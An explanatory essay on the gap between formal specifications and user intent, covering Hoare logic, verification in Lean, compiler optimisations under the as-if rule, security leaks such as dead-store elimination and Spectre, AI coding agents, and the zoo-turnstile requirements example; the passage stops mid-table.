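# Formal Specifications and User Intent: What Specifications Leave Out and How Systems Infer What People Want

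## Programs, specifications and what people want

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers write specifications for sorting routines, file formats and communication protocols, and many tools can check a program against them. User intent is what the user wants from a program, such as a correct payroll or a mailing list without duplicates, including the parts that the user never wrote down or never thought about. The gap between specification and intent is as old as programming, but it matters more now that language models write a great deal of code from instructions in ordinary English.

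In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions. He gave rules for proving that a program does so, but they apply only after someone has described those intentions rigorously, as assertions about the values of the program's variables. The rules don't help with writing that description.

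### Behaviour as a relation and as a sequence

The simplest programs take an input, produce an output and stop. The behaviour of such a program can be described by a relation, a set of pairs that matches each input with every output the program may give for it. In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, Meyer and Weber (2025) build a theory of programming from a relation, called the postcondition, and a set of permitted inputs, called the precondition. For square roots, the postcondition contains the pairs in which the output squared equals (approximately) the input, and the precondition contains the real numbers from zero upwards. If the precondition included all real numbers, the program would have to return a real square root of −4, which doesn't exist. Meyer and Weber call an unhandled case like this a bug. The postcondition also pairs 4 with both 2 and −2, so a program may return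 either root.

Their definition covers both programs and specifications, which differ only in role. An assignment such as x := x + 1 is an implementation to the programmer who writes it, but a specification to the writer of the compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. A program meets a specification if, for every input in the specification's precondition, it produces an output and every output it can produce forms a permitted pair with that input. A specification is thus a predicate on behaviour, which is true or false for the values from a given run.

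Hoare writes the link between a program and its specification as P {Q} R, meaning that if P holds before program Q starts, R holds when Q finishes. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The postcondition requires a quotient q and a remainder r such that x = r + y × q and r is less than y, and there is no precondition. If y is zero, the loop runs for ever, but the proved statement is still true because the notation covers only runs that finish. Hoare points out that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops.

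Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, calls programs that take input, produce output and halt "traditional", and contrasts them with concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. Many useful programs, such as web servers, should never stop, so they have no final output to judge. For these programs, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ and so on, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

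Alpern and Schneider distinguish two classes of property. A safety property rules out something bad, such as two processes being in the same protected section of code at once, and any violation happens at an identifiable moment. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as an answer to every request, and however a run has begun, the good thing may still happen. A tester who watches a server for an hour may therefore see it violate a safety property but can never see it violate a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. When y is zero, Hoare's division program runs forever, so it satisfies the safety part of correctness, which is never to stop with a wrong answer, but fails the liveness part, which is to stop.

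### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, takes a request that sounds too plain to go wrong: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one person expects [1,2,3,4], with a single copy of each number. Another expects [1,3,4], because 2 occurred twice and should vanish altogether. The example comes from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises for testing models that write code. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, noticed that the exercise's description fits both readings, although its author meant the second. Each reading makes a one-line program:

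```python
def keep_one_copy(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def keep_only_singles(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

The first program builds a dictionary, which holds each number once in order of first appearance, and lists its contents. The second keeps a number only if it occurs exactly once in the input. Neither contains a mistake that a reader of the code alone could point to. A postcondition separates them:

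```python
all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

The condition requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The first program fails this condition on the sample list because its result contains 2. GPT-4 produced the condition from the ambiguous description, along with another meant for the other reading. A programmer can compare the two and tell which one matches the intended meaning.

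The first reading leaves open which copy to keep. Wolfram's *DeleteDuplicates* keeps the first occurrence of each element, which gives [1,2,3,4]. The Common Lisp function of nearly the same name deletes the earlier copies. *Remove-duplicates*, a manual page for ACL2, a theorem prover built on Common Lisp, gives [1,3,2,4] for the same list. The difference matters to someone who wants a club's members in order of joining, but not to someone who only wants to count them.

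### Intent as a set of acceptable programs

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) model a user's intent as the set U of all programs the user would accept. The set usually has many members, because a job can be done in many ways and users tolerate some extras. For example, a person who asks for a copy of a code repository will seldom mind if the program first installs the tool that fetches it. No computation can directly test whether a program belongs to U, because only the user knows what they want, and the user may be unable to read the program.

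Let S be the set of programs that meet a specification, and U the set the user would accept. The specification is sound if U lies inside S, meaning it rejects nothing the user would accept. It is complete if S lies inside U, meaning it rejects everything the user would not accept. (Logicians use "sound" differently, for a proof system that proves nothing false.) The condition "true", which Endres and colleagues give as the degenerate case, accepts every program, so it is sound but almost useless. A specification can also be too strict. Suppose a user wants only the unrepeated numbers, in any order. A specification that requires exactly the output of `keep_only_singles` is complete for this user but unsound, because it rejects a program that returns [4,3,1].

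The postcondition above is sound for the second reading but far from complete, since it accepts an empty list. Lahiri adds a second line, which requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result:

```python
all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

| Result for [1,2,3,2,4] | First line alone | Both lines |
|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | accepted | accepted |
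| [1,2,3,4] | rejected | rejected |
| [] | accepted | rejected |
| [4,3,1] | accepted | accepted |
| [1,1,3,4] | accepted | accepted |

The last row is hard to defend as an answer to any request to remove duplicates, but whether [4,3,1] is a fault depends on the user. The shortest way to exclude both is to require that the result equal `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`, which is the program itself. This fits Meyer and Weber's view, but it means that someone who hoped to check a specification instead of reading code now has to read the code. Researchers can estimate soundness and completeness from samples, but the definitions refer to a set that nobody can list.

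### Whether the code meets the specification

Three common ways to check a program against a specification differ in which runs they cover. Testing covers a finite number of inputs that someone chose in advance. The input [1,2,3,2,4] exposes the difference between the two programs, but both pass on [1,2,3]. Runtime checks evaluate the condition on every run in actual use, which takes some time and catches an error only when it occurs. Proof covers all the inputs that the precondition allows, before anyone runs the program. It needs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification.

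ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes using both testing and proof on a function that builds a decoding table for the Zstandard compression format. The format's published standard includes three sample tables, which serve as three tests. The post also states a theorem in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, that every table the function can produce has the right size, each symbol has its proper share of entries, every decoding step leads to a valid entry, and for each symbol in use, exactly one of its entries leads to any given next entry. Proofs of this kind used to be very laborious. The engineers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and implementation. Several language models now prove the table theorem in about 20 minutes.

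The tests are still needed even when the proof is quick. The theorem begins "if the function produces a table", so a function that never produces one would satisfy it, but would fail on the three samples. It is also unclear whether the 20-minute figure would hold for larger systems, where ImperialViolet warns that the effort may grow badly.

A proof also assumes, as Hoare noted in 1969, that the compiler and the hardware behave as the axioms state. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent searched for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library with a machine-checked proof that decompression restores any data under one gigabyte. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many machine-generated inputs to find crashes. In more than 105 million executions, it found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs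 that the proofs didn't cover. One was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The other was a crash in the part that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. This is a strong result for the verified code, but it also shows how much the assurance from a proof depends on which parts of the system it covers.

The proof checker can fail too. On July 25, 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel (the small core that checks every proof) and an independent checker accepted it, and three days later a researcher traced the result to a bug in the kernel. Days before, Lean (2026) had released a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program pass off any statement as proved. According to the release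 notes, the recommended method for checking possibly dishonest proofs was unaffected. Such flaws call for care with proofs from untrusted authors, but proof still gives stronger assurance than testing.

### Whether the specification matches the intent

No proof can show that a specification matches what the user intends, because a proof needs a formal statement at both ends and intent is not one. Perlis (1982) wrote in *Epigrams on Programming*, "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition of liveness was correct, since "good thing" is not a well-defined concept. They instead defended the definition by pointing to its simple mathematical form and asking anyone who preferred a narrower one to produce a property that met theirs but was plainly not liveness. A user can test a specification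 in much the same way, by looking for a result that satisfies it but that the user would refuse.

A more complete specification is still a formal text, and somebody has to compare it with what people want. Early methods for concurrent programs proved only selected properties, so a program could still be wrong in other ways. *Specifying Concurrent Program Modules* was part of the response to this problem, and its published summary describes a search for specifications so complete that a system which meets them "really is correct". Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that full verification moves the burden of precision onto the specification, which for a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Even a theorem that looks strong can leave out something people want. For example, lean-zip's guarantee that decompression undoes compression,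 taken alone, also holds for two functions that copy their input and compress nothing.

Councilman and colleagues conclude that the user must confirm the match. They consider this requirement inherent in the problem and think no better design would remove it. But users make mistakes. For example, the numerical library numpy is packaged as python3-numpy on the Debian operating system, and a user who does not know this may approve a specification with the wrong name. The researchers propose writing just "numpy" in the text the user reads and having a trusted knowledge base supply the package name for each system, so that users judge only what they are able to judge.

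### Stating, delegating or inferring

When a request for a program leaves a choice open, anyone who wants the program or has to judge it can state the choice, leave it to a tool that preserves meaning, or have a person or a system infer it.

Specifying a detail takes the user's attention, so it is most worthwhile when the detail separates acceptable programs from unacceptable ones, as the choice between the two readings of "remove duplicates" does. Users can leave a choice to a tool when they would accept every outcome. D'Aprano (2007), in *how to remove multiple occurrences of a string within a list?*, explained that the one-line program for the second reading is slow because it walks through the whole list again for each element. A program that counts all the numbers in one pass returns the same list sooner. A user who cares only about the list can let a tool make that replacement, just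 as programmers let a compiler decide how to use the processor's registers. But the user may need to specify which copy of a number to keep, because that choice changes the result.

Everything else gets inferred, whether or not anyone decided that it should be. Programmers have long had to guess how other people's libraries behave from a short description and a few function signatures, as Imperial College London observes, and a language model has to guess what a person wants in a similar way. Lahiri reports that a model asked simply to remove duplicates will typically keep one copy of each number, which is a reasonable guess but not the intended behaviour in the HumanEval exercise. Councilman and colleagues asked six models for code to copy a file from one path to another in Ansible, a language for administering remote computers. They meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six models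 wrote code to copy the file from the controlling computer to the remote one, perhaps because Ansible's copy command does that by default.

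## Decisions left to compilers and hardware

Compilers, database engines and processors make most of the choices involved in running a program, and programmers rarely look at the results. The main ones are:

| Choice | Tool | What the tool settles |
|---|---|---|
| Register allocation | Compiler | Which values sit in the processor's few fastest storage slots, called registers |
| Inlining | Compiler | Whether to copy a function's body into the code that calls it |
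| Instruction order | Compiler and processor | The sequence in which independent steps run |
| Vectorisation | Compiler | Whether one instruction handles several numbers at once |
| Memory reclamation | Garbage collector | When to reuse memory that the program can no longer reach |
| Query planning | Database engine | Which tables and indexes to read, and in what order |
| Caching | Processor | Which data to keep in small, fast memory close at hand |
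| Branch prediction | Processor | Which way to continue before a test has finished |

C still has two keywords from the time when programmers made some of these choices by hand. Programmers wrote `register` before a variable to ask the compiler to keep it in a register, and `inline` before a function to ask for inlining. The C standard calls both requests "suggestions". According to Microchip's *Hints*, a compiler manual page, `register` has no effect in that compiler, and inlining happens only at optimisation level 2 or above. The manual for GCC, the usual compiler on Linux, lists only a few cases in which `register` still changes the machine code, such as when optimisation is off.

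Compilers took over assigning values to registers because the best choice depends on facts that are tedious to track by hand. The processor in a typical PC has 16 general-purpose registers, and a function may use far more values than that. The compiler works out which values the program needs at the same time. Values that are never needed together can share a register, and when too many are needed at once, the compiler keeps some in memory. Adding one line to the function can change all of these assignments.

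A garbage collector follows references from the variables in use and reclaims every object it can't reach. It needs no information about what an object was for, because an object the program can't reach can't affect any later result.

Database engines choose between plans that can differ enormously in speed. Suppose a club keeps a table of a million members, and someone asks for the names of those who joined on 1 May 2020:

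```sql
SELECT name FROM members WHERE joined = '2020-05-01';
```

The engine can read every row or look up the date in an index, if there is one. If 20 people joined that day, the index saves nearly all the reading. If the query asked for everyone who joined after 1990 and that was most of the club, reading the whole table would probably be faster, because using the index would mean fetching rows from scattered places on the disk. The engine uses statistics about its tables to estimate how much work each plan would take, then runs the one with the lowest estimate. It may also return the rows in any order, so someone who wants the members in order of joining has to add `ORDER BY joined`.

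### One loop under the as-if rule

Under the as-if rule, a C compiler may change a program in any way that keeps its observable behaviour the same. cppreference's *As-if rule* defines this behaviour as accesses to variables marked `volatile`, the data in files when the program ends, and the prompts that a user sees before typing. It does not include running time or the contents of ordinary memory.

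The following function adds up 65,536 whole numbers:

```c
int sum(const int *a) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 65536; i++)
        total += a[i];
    return total;
}
```

A literal translation would keep `total` and `i` in memory. On each pass through the loop, it would fetch `i`, work out the address of `a[i]`, fetch that number, fetch `total`, add the two, store the sum, increase `i` and compare it with 65,536. An optimising compiler produces very different code, in roughly these steps.

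The compiler first rewrites the loop in a standard form. In *Going loopy*, Godbolt (2025) found that loops written in several styles compiled to identical machine code for this reason. The compiler then moves `total` and `i` into registers, which is safe because no other code can access them. Next, it removes `i`, because the loop needs only the address of the next number. The machine code increases that address directly and stops at the end of the array.

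The biggest gain comes from vectorisation. For a loop of this kind, Godbolt's *When SIMD Fails* (2025) shows machine code that keeps eight subtotals in one wide register. A single instruction adds eight new numbers, one to each subtotal, so the loop runs 8,192 times instead of 65,536. After the loop, a few instructions add the top four subtotals to the bottom four, then two to two, then one to one. If another function calls `sum`, the compiler may also inline this code there.

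The source code adds the numbers from first to last, but the compiled code puts every eighth number in the same group and adds each of the eight groups separately. For whole numbers, the grouping doesn't change the final sum, even if a subtotal overflows, because machine addition wraps around when a number gets too big.

The grouping does matter for floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values, because the machine rounds after every addition. In single precision, (−100,000,000 + 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but −100,000,000 + (100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. When Godbolt changed the array to floating-point numbers, the compiler still handled eight per round but added them one at a time, in the original order. A programmer who would accept either sum can add an annotation that lets GCC regroup the additions in that one function.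 Compiler options can allow regrouping throughout a program, but they can change results in places the programmer wasn't thinking about.

Compilers sometimes add code to stay within the rule. In *SIMD City* (2025), Godbolt's loop replaces each element of one array with the larger of itself and its counterpart in a second array. Processing eight elements at a time would give wrong answers if the two arrays overlapped in memory in certain ways. The compiler can't determine in advance whether they will, so it produces a fast loop, a slow loop, and a test that picks between them when the program runs. The rule also permits very large changes. In Godbolt's *When compilers surprise you* (2025), Clang, another C compiler, replaced a loop that adds up the whole numbers below v with a few instructions that compute v(v − 1)/2.

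### Branch prediction and speculative execution

Processors reorder and anticipate work too. A modern processor starts an instruction long before the previous ones have finished, which causes difficulty at a branch, where the next instruction depends on a test such as "is this the end of the array?". If the processor waited for each test, it would stand idle for perhaps 15 cycles, or ticks of its clock. It runs ahead instead, in a sequence that *Penetrating Shields* (2023) describes:

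1. The processor predicts the outcome of the test.
2. It runs the instructions on the predicted path and treats their results as provisional.
3. When the test finishes, it compares the real outcome with the prediction.
4. If they agree, the results become permanent. If they differ, the processor discards those instructions, restores the earlier state and takes the other path.

Working ahead on a prediction is called speculative execution. It saves time only if most predictions are right, and a simple method predicts most branches correctly. The processor keeps a two-bit counter for each branch, with a value from 0 to 3. It predicts "taken" (the program will jump) at 2 or 3, and "not taken" at 0 or 1. It adds one to the counter each time the branch is taken, up to 3, and subtracts one each time it is not, down to 0.

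Consider a loop that jumps back to its start nine times and then ends. If it has run before, the counter goes through these values:

| Pass | Counter before | Prediction | Outcome | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | taken | taken | 3 |
| 2 to 9 | 3 | taken | taken | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | taken | not taken | 2 |

The processor is wrong once in ten predictions. The counter finishes at 2, so the first prediction is right the next time the loop runs. A one-bit method, which predicts whatever happened last time, would be wrong twice, when the loop ends and when it restarts.

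If 20% of instructions are branches like this one, mispredicted 10% of the time, and each wrong prediction wastes 15 cycles, the average delay is 0.2 × 0.1 × 15 = 0.3 cycles per instruction. A processor that otherwise finished one instruction per cycle would now need 1.3 cycles for each. One that could finish four per cycle would go from 0.25 to 0.55 cycles per instruction and run at less than half its former speed, so fast processors need much better predictors.

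Modern predictors get most of their improvement from using patterns in past outcomes. In this example, the last nine outcomes are all "taken" only when the loop is about to end, so a predictor that keeps a separate counter for each pattern of nine outcomes soon learns to predict the exit as well. Real predictors combine the histories of many branches, often in several tables that cover different lengths of history, and some also count how many times a loop usually repeats. If the error rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the average delay in this example falls to 0.03 cycles per instruction.

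### Why the delegation works

Source code is a specification for the compiler. The language lets a compiler produce different machine programs from the same source program and treats them all as equivalent. The compiler can therefore choose among them by estimating properties such as running time or code size, without information about what the program is for. If its estimate is poor, the program runs slowly but gives the right answer, and the user can measure the delay. Similarly, a wrong branch prediction in hardware wastes 15 cycles but doesn't change the result.

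The delegation is safe when S lies inside U, meaning that the source code is a complete specification. Most source code is close enough to complete that nobody thinks about the difference. But if the user cares about something outside the language's definition of behaviour, a correct compiler can choose a program in S that the user would reject.

D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, explain this in terms of what an observer can see. In their example, one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. An observer who sees only the final value of y gets 6 from both and can't tell them apart, but one who also sees x can. Proofs that an optimisation is correct generally assume an observer who sees only what the language defines. An attacker may also be able to time the program or read memory that it has finished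 using.

People disagree about who is at fault in such cases. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes compiler developers who expect users to follow the language specification strictly and know all its assumptions, and users who wrongly assume that their code is secure. Both positions are reasonable, but the compiler developers expect a great deal of ordinary programmers, as the following cases show.

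### Safety checks that disappear

The C standard leaves some operations undefined, which means it sets no requirements for a program that performs them. Examples include reading through a null pointer (one that points to nothing) and adding two signed integers whose sum is too big to store. Processors handle these cases differently, and a uniform result would require extra instructions. The C standards committee chose to trust programmers to avoid such operations, so a compiler may assume that they never happen.

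Suppose a programmer writes `if (x + 100 < x)` to detect a sum that is too big. For x = 2,147,483,600, 32-bit hardware typically wraps round to −2,147,483,596, and the check works. A compiler that assumes no overflow can treat the condition as always false and delete the check. In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (2013), Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues found that a version of GCC from 2001 already did so. They also describe a Linux kernel function that read through a pointer before testing whether the pointer was null. GCC inferred from the read that the pointer couldn't be null and removed the test, which turned a mild bug into one that attackers could exploit.

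Wang and colleagues call such code unstable. They define it by comparing C with C*, a version of C that gives undefined operations the meaning programmers tend to expect, such as wrapping round when arithmetic overflows. Code is unstable if the rules of C allow a compiler to change it in a way that the rules of C* don't. Their tool, Stack, looks for code that an optimiser removes only when it may assume that nothing undefined happens. It found 160 bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. The researchers estimated that 40% of the 8,575 Debian packages containing C or C++ code had unstable code. These numbers are from 2013 and don't describe today's software, but the method is still instructive because C* is in effect a written guess at what programmers meant.

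Turning down optimisation is not a reliable remedy. In tests of 12 compilers, some deleted checks even at the lowest level. It is better to define what the operation does. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1, released in 2026, list a new attribute that makes overflow in a chosen type either wrap round or stop the program, though it still requires an experimental option. Stopping the program requires a check, and both choices rule out some optimisations, including some that speed up loops. The effect on speed probably depends on the program. Popescu compared the OpenBSD operating system with and without optimisations based on undefined behaviour, and argues that they do little for its speed.

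### Secrets that stay in memory

A careful program overwrites a password or key when it has finished with it, so that nobody can find it later in memory. D'Silva and colleagues give an outline like this:

```c
void crypt(void) {
    int key = read_key();
    /* work with the key */
    key = 0;
}
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, so the assignment can't affect the output. Compilers remove such an assignment, known as a dead store, and the key stays in memory. Researchers have formally proved that the removal is correct. Other standard optimisations can have similar effects. Inlining a function that handles a password can keep the password in memory for as long as the calling function runs. A compiler may also move an assignment ahead of the test that guards it, so a secret reaches memory even when the program lacks the privileges to use it.

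A special function that the compiler must not remove, such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory`, solves the simplest case and barely slows the program, but programmers have to know that an ordinary assignment isn't enough. They can also mark the variable `volatile`, though D'Silva and colleagues report that developers often misuse this keyword and that compilers have handled it wrongly. Switching off every optimisation would make programs about five times slower. LLVM's 2026 release removes more stores to C++ objects at the end of their life than earlier releases did, though an option turns this off.

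Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a compiler's removal of dead stores has introduced a new leak, although checking whether the removal preserves the program's output is fairly quick. They offer a method that never adds a leak but may keep some stores it could have safely removed.

### Code that should take the same time for every secret

If a program does more work when a bit of a secret key is 1 than when it is 0, an attacker who times many runs may be able to work out the bit. Cryptographers therefore write constant-time code, in which neither the path through the program nor the memory addresses it uses depend on a secret. To choose between x and y according to a secret bit, they avoid `if` and build a mask, which is all ones when the bit is 1 and all zeros when it is 0:

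```c
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

The processor does the same operations in both cases. But LLVM, the compiler framework that includes Clang, can recognize this pattern as a choice between two values and replace it with a single internal "select" operation. A later stage may compile the select to a conditional move, which takes the same time for either value, or to a branch, whose timing depends on which value is chosen.

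Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor with many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran each program with different secret keys and compared the steps it took. After filtering out known faults in the source code, they found that 7.5% of the 5,716 compiled programs contained at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% contained at least one memory access that did. These leaks appeared in five of the libraries, including HACL*, whose source code had been formally proved free of them. Programs compiled for less common processors had more leaks, and newer compilers tended to introduce more than older ones. The filtering was imperfect and not every leak is exploitable, but the tests could also miss leaks because they covered only a few runs of each program.

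*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) cites exploitable timing leaks in Kyber and HQC, two encryption schemes from the American competition for new standards. Compilers had translated a division by a fixed number into an instruction whose running time depends on the number being divided.

Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, looked for the compiler optimisations that introduce leaks into constant-time code. In the BearSSL library's RSA encryption code, three different LLVM optimisations could each introduce a secret-dependent branch. When the researchers disabled the first, the second introduced a branch, and when they disabled that too, the third did. With a handful of optimisations off, LLVM and GCC introduced no leaks into any of the constant-time code the researchers tested. The average slowdown was between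 0.4% and 3.3%, depending on the compiler and library, which was small compared with the variation between individual operations. This remedy needs no change to the source code, but the researchers had to find the optimisations by hand, some of the options for disabling them are undocumented, and another version of the compiler may behave differently.

A more lasting remedy is to let programmers tell the compiler what they need. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) proposes a built-in function, `__builtin_ct_select`, that chooses between two values and must stay constant-time through every stage of compilation. Early tests found little slowdown and no leaks. Adoption has been slow. In a review of the proposed code, *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, Friedman (2025) was "still generally skeptical of this approach",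 and the change was still being tested in May 2026.

Researchers can also extend the meaning of a program to include what an attacker could learn from its timing, as *Smooth, Integrated Proofs* does. A proof that the compiler preserves meaning then covers timing leaks too. Compilers with such guarantees exist, but Geimer and Maurice report that few people use them, because they support fewer processors and produce slower programs than GCC and LLVM. Developers can test the compiled program with any compiler, but *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) found only two libraries that test for constant time as part of their development.

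### Spectre

Even a perfect compiler can't prevent a leak that comes from the processor. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher et al., 2018) describes a family of attacks on speculative execution. A typical target is code that checks whether a position lies inside an array before reading the value there.

The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor starts predicting that the check will pass, then supplies a position outside the array, where a secret is stored. The processor predicts that the check will pass, reads the secret and uses it to compute the address of a second read, which brings the memory at that address into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards the instructions and restores its registers, but, as *SoK* (2021) explains, the cache keeps its new contents. The attacker times reads from different addresses and deduces the secret from the one that is now fast.

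Kocher and colleagues used this method to read the whole memory of a test program, including its secrets. They also showed that code on a web page could break out of the browser's protections. The processors worked as their designers intended, because the rules for a processor's instructions define the result of each instruction but not the state of the cache.

The simplest defence is to make the processor wait at every branch until the test has finished. With the figures used above, this would add 0.2 × 15 = 3 cycles per instruction, ten times as many as the simple two-bit predictor's mistakes add. Practical defences are therefore selective. One in LLVM, called speculative load hardening, tracks whether the processor has gone down a wrong path and uses this to block leaks. *VellSSLH* (2026) presents a version in which programmers mark which inputs are secret and the compiler works out where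 protection is needed. Its guarantees rest on more than 337,000 lines of code and machine-checked proof, but the proof covers LLVM's internal form of the program. The last step to machine code relies on a separate argument that holds only under certain conditions.

### Compilers and AI coding agents

An AI coding agent also fills in details that its user left out, but some of its choices change what the program does. A compiler may speed up `keep_one_copy`, the first of the two duplicate-removing programs in the previous section, but it must not turn it into `keep_only_singles`. An agent asked to "remove duplicates" could write either one, and it cannot tell which the user wanted by comparing their running time or code size.

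Like compilers, agents choose how to implement a program, but these choices can be hard to separate from choices about what the program does. An agent asked to make a slow function faster might, in the same edit, change which duplicate the function keeps. Using the old function as a specification for the new one could expose the difference, but a new feature has no old function to compare with.

*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* proposes making the agent's task more like the compiler's. Programmers who use databases save their SQL queries and throw away the query plans, because the engine can always make new ones. If they have to influence the plan, for example by asking for an index, they save that instruction too. Under the proposal, ordinary code would be like a query plan, and tools would regenerate it whenever the requirements change. People would keep and review a specification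 in an unambiguous language. AI could help draft it from conversations and examples, but English would not be the final authority.

The proposal requires a machine-checked proof that each generated program meets the specification, and a specification so precise that every program that meets it is acceptable. To test the specification, the author suggests that a company imagine its biggest competitor writing any program that satisfies it. If the company would be content with the result, it doesn't matter that the tool produces a different program each time. The variation is even useful, because a later version may be faster.

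This is a sound account of when people can stop reading generated code, but the second condition is very hard to meet. C has had a detailed standard for decades, and its compiler writers are not hostile competitors, yet their compilers have still deleted safety checks and produced programs that leaked keys. SQL doesn't fully meet the condition either. The author concedes that queries rarely state how fast they must run, and that expert users therefore spend a lot of time tuning them. The author proposes adding performance and similar requirements to the specification, but this only covers requirements that somebody thinks of.

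Users also come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised. The author mainly responds that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help to avoid them. That would do little to help users who already depend on one. For example, a club secretary's query with no `ORDER BY` might list members in order of joining for years, until the engine switches to a faster plan that returns them in a different order.

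## Writing a specification, and what it leaves out

People who commission a program usually want a change in the world, such as shorter queues or fewer payroll errors, but a program can only read inputs and produce outputs. Requirements engineers, who study what a system should do before anyone builds it, connect the two in three steps. They name the requirement, a condition the customer wants to hold in the world. They state the domain knowledge, the relevant facts that hold whatever the machine does. Then they write the specification, which describes what the machine must do at the points where it interacts with the world.

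Zave and Jackson set out how these fit together in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* lists their definitions for students. The scheme fits on one line:

domain knowledge, specification ⊢ requirement

The sign ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows logically from those on the left. If the facts are true and the machine meets its specification, the requirement must hold.

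### A turnstile at a zoo

For a complete example, Zave recommends *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995), which is about a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The mechanism already exists, and the developers have to write the software that controls it. A visitor pushes the barrier to a middle position, from which it swings round by itself and nudges the visitor into the zoo. When the lock is on, nobody can push the barrier that far.

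The developers first list the relevant events: a coin, a push, an entry, a lock signal and an unlock signal. This list defines what the requirement is about. Jackson and Zave point out that without it, someone could argue that the requirement is really about the zoo's profits and recommend selling the land.

The customer's first requirement is that entries never outnumber coins. Coins and entries don't have to alternate, because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class at once. The second requirement is that people who have paid can get in. Software can't guarantee this, because a queue or a police cordon might stop them. The developers therefore promise only that the machine won't stop them.

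Neither requirement is a specification yet. The machine has no sensor for entries and can't make anyone insert a coin. It can only detect coins and pushes, and lock or unlock the barrier. To bridge the gap, the developers need facts about the turnstile:

- Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
- At least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 between that entry and the next push.

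By the first fact, entries never outnumber pushes. If the machine also keeps pushes from outnumbering coins, then entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins, and the first requirement holds. Call a coin unused if no push has yet followed from it. The specification then has five rules:

1. Starting from a locked barrier, the machine sends unlock and lock signals in turn.
2. If the barrier is locked and there is no unused coin, it must not unlock.
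3. If the barrier is locked and there is an unused coin, it must unlock within 250 milliseconds.
4. If the barrier is unlocked and there is an unused coin, it must not lock.
5. If the barrier is unlocked and there is no unused coin, it must lock within 760 milliseconds.

The 760 milliseconds are the shortest possible time between two pushes. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that uses some of this time, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. When a teacher pays for two pupils, the counts go as follows:

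| Event | Coins | Pushes | Entries | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep the barrier locked |
| First coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unlock within 250 ms |
| Second coin | 2 | 0 | 0 | Leave it unlocked |
| First pupil pushes | 2 | 1 | 0 | Leave it unlocked |
| First pupil enters | 2 | 1 | 1 | Leave it unlocked |
| Second pupil pushes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Lock within 760 ms |
| Second pupil enters | 2 | 2 | 2 | Lock before the 760 ms run out |

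The programmer who receives the five rules doesn't need to know what a zoo is. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) makes this part of the definition of a specification, which gives the programmer enough information to build the machine without further knowledge of its environment.

The domain knowledge matters as much as the rules. Suppose the hydraulic damper wears out, so that a visitor gets through in 200 milliseconds. The next visitor can then push after 210 milliseconds, while the machine may wait 760 milliseconds before it locks. That visitor can get in free even though the software meets its specification.

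Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, separates four things to check: whether the program meets the specification, whether the specification and the domain knowledge together imply the requirements, whether the developers found all the requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the world. Proof can settle the first two, but for the others somebody has to talk to the customer and look at the turnstile.

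### From tests to languages that generate code

Lahiri arranges several forms of specification from partial to complete. The table illustrates them with a function that returns the elements shared by two lists, except in the last row, where the form of specification requires a narrower kind of task.

| Form | What someone writes | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | `common([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) == [2,3]` | The chosen inputs | Low, in any programming language |
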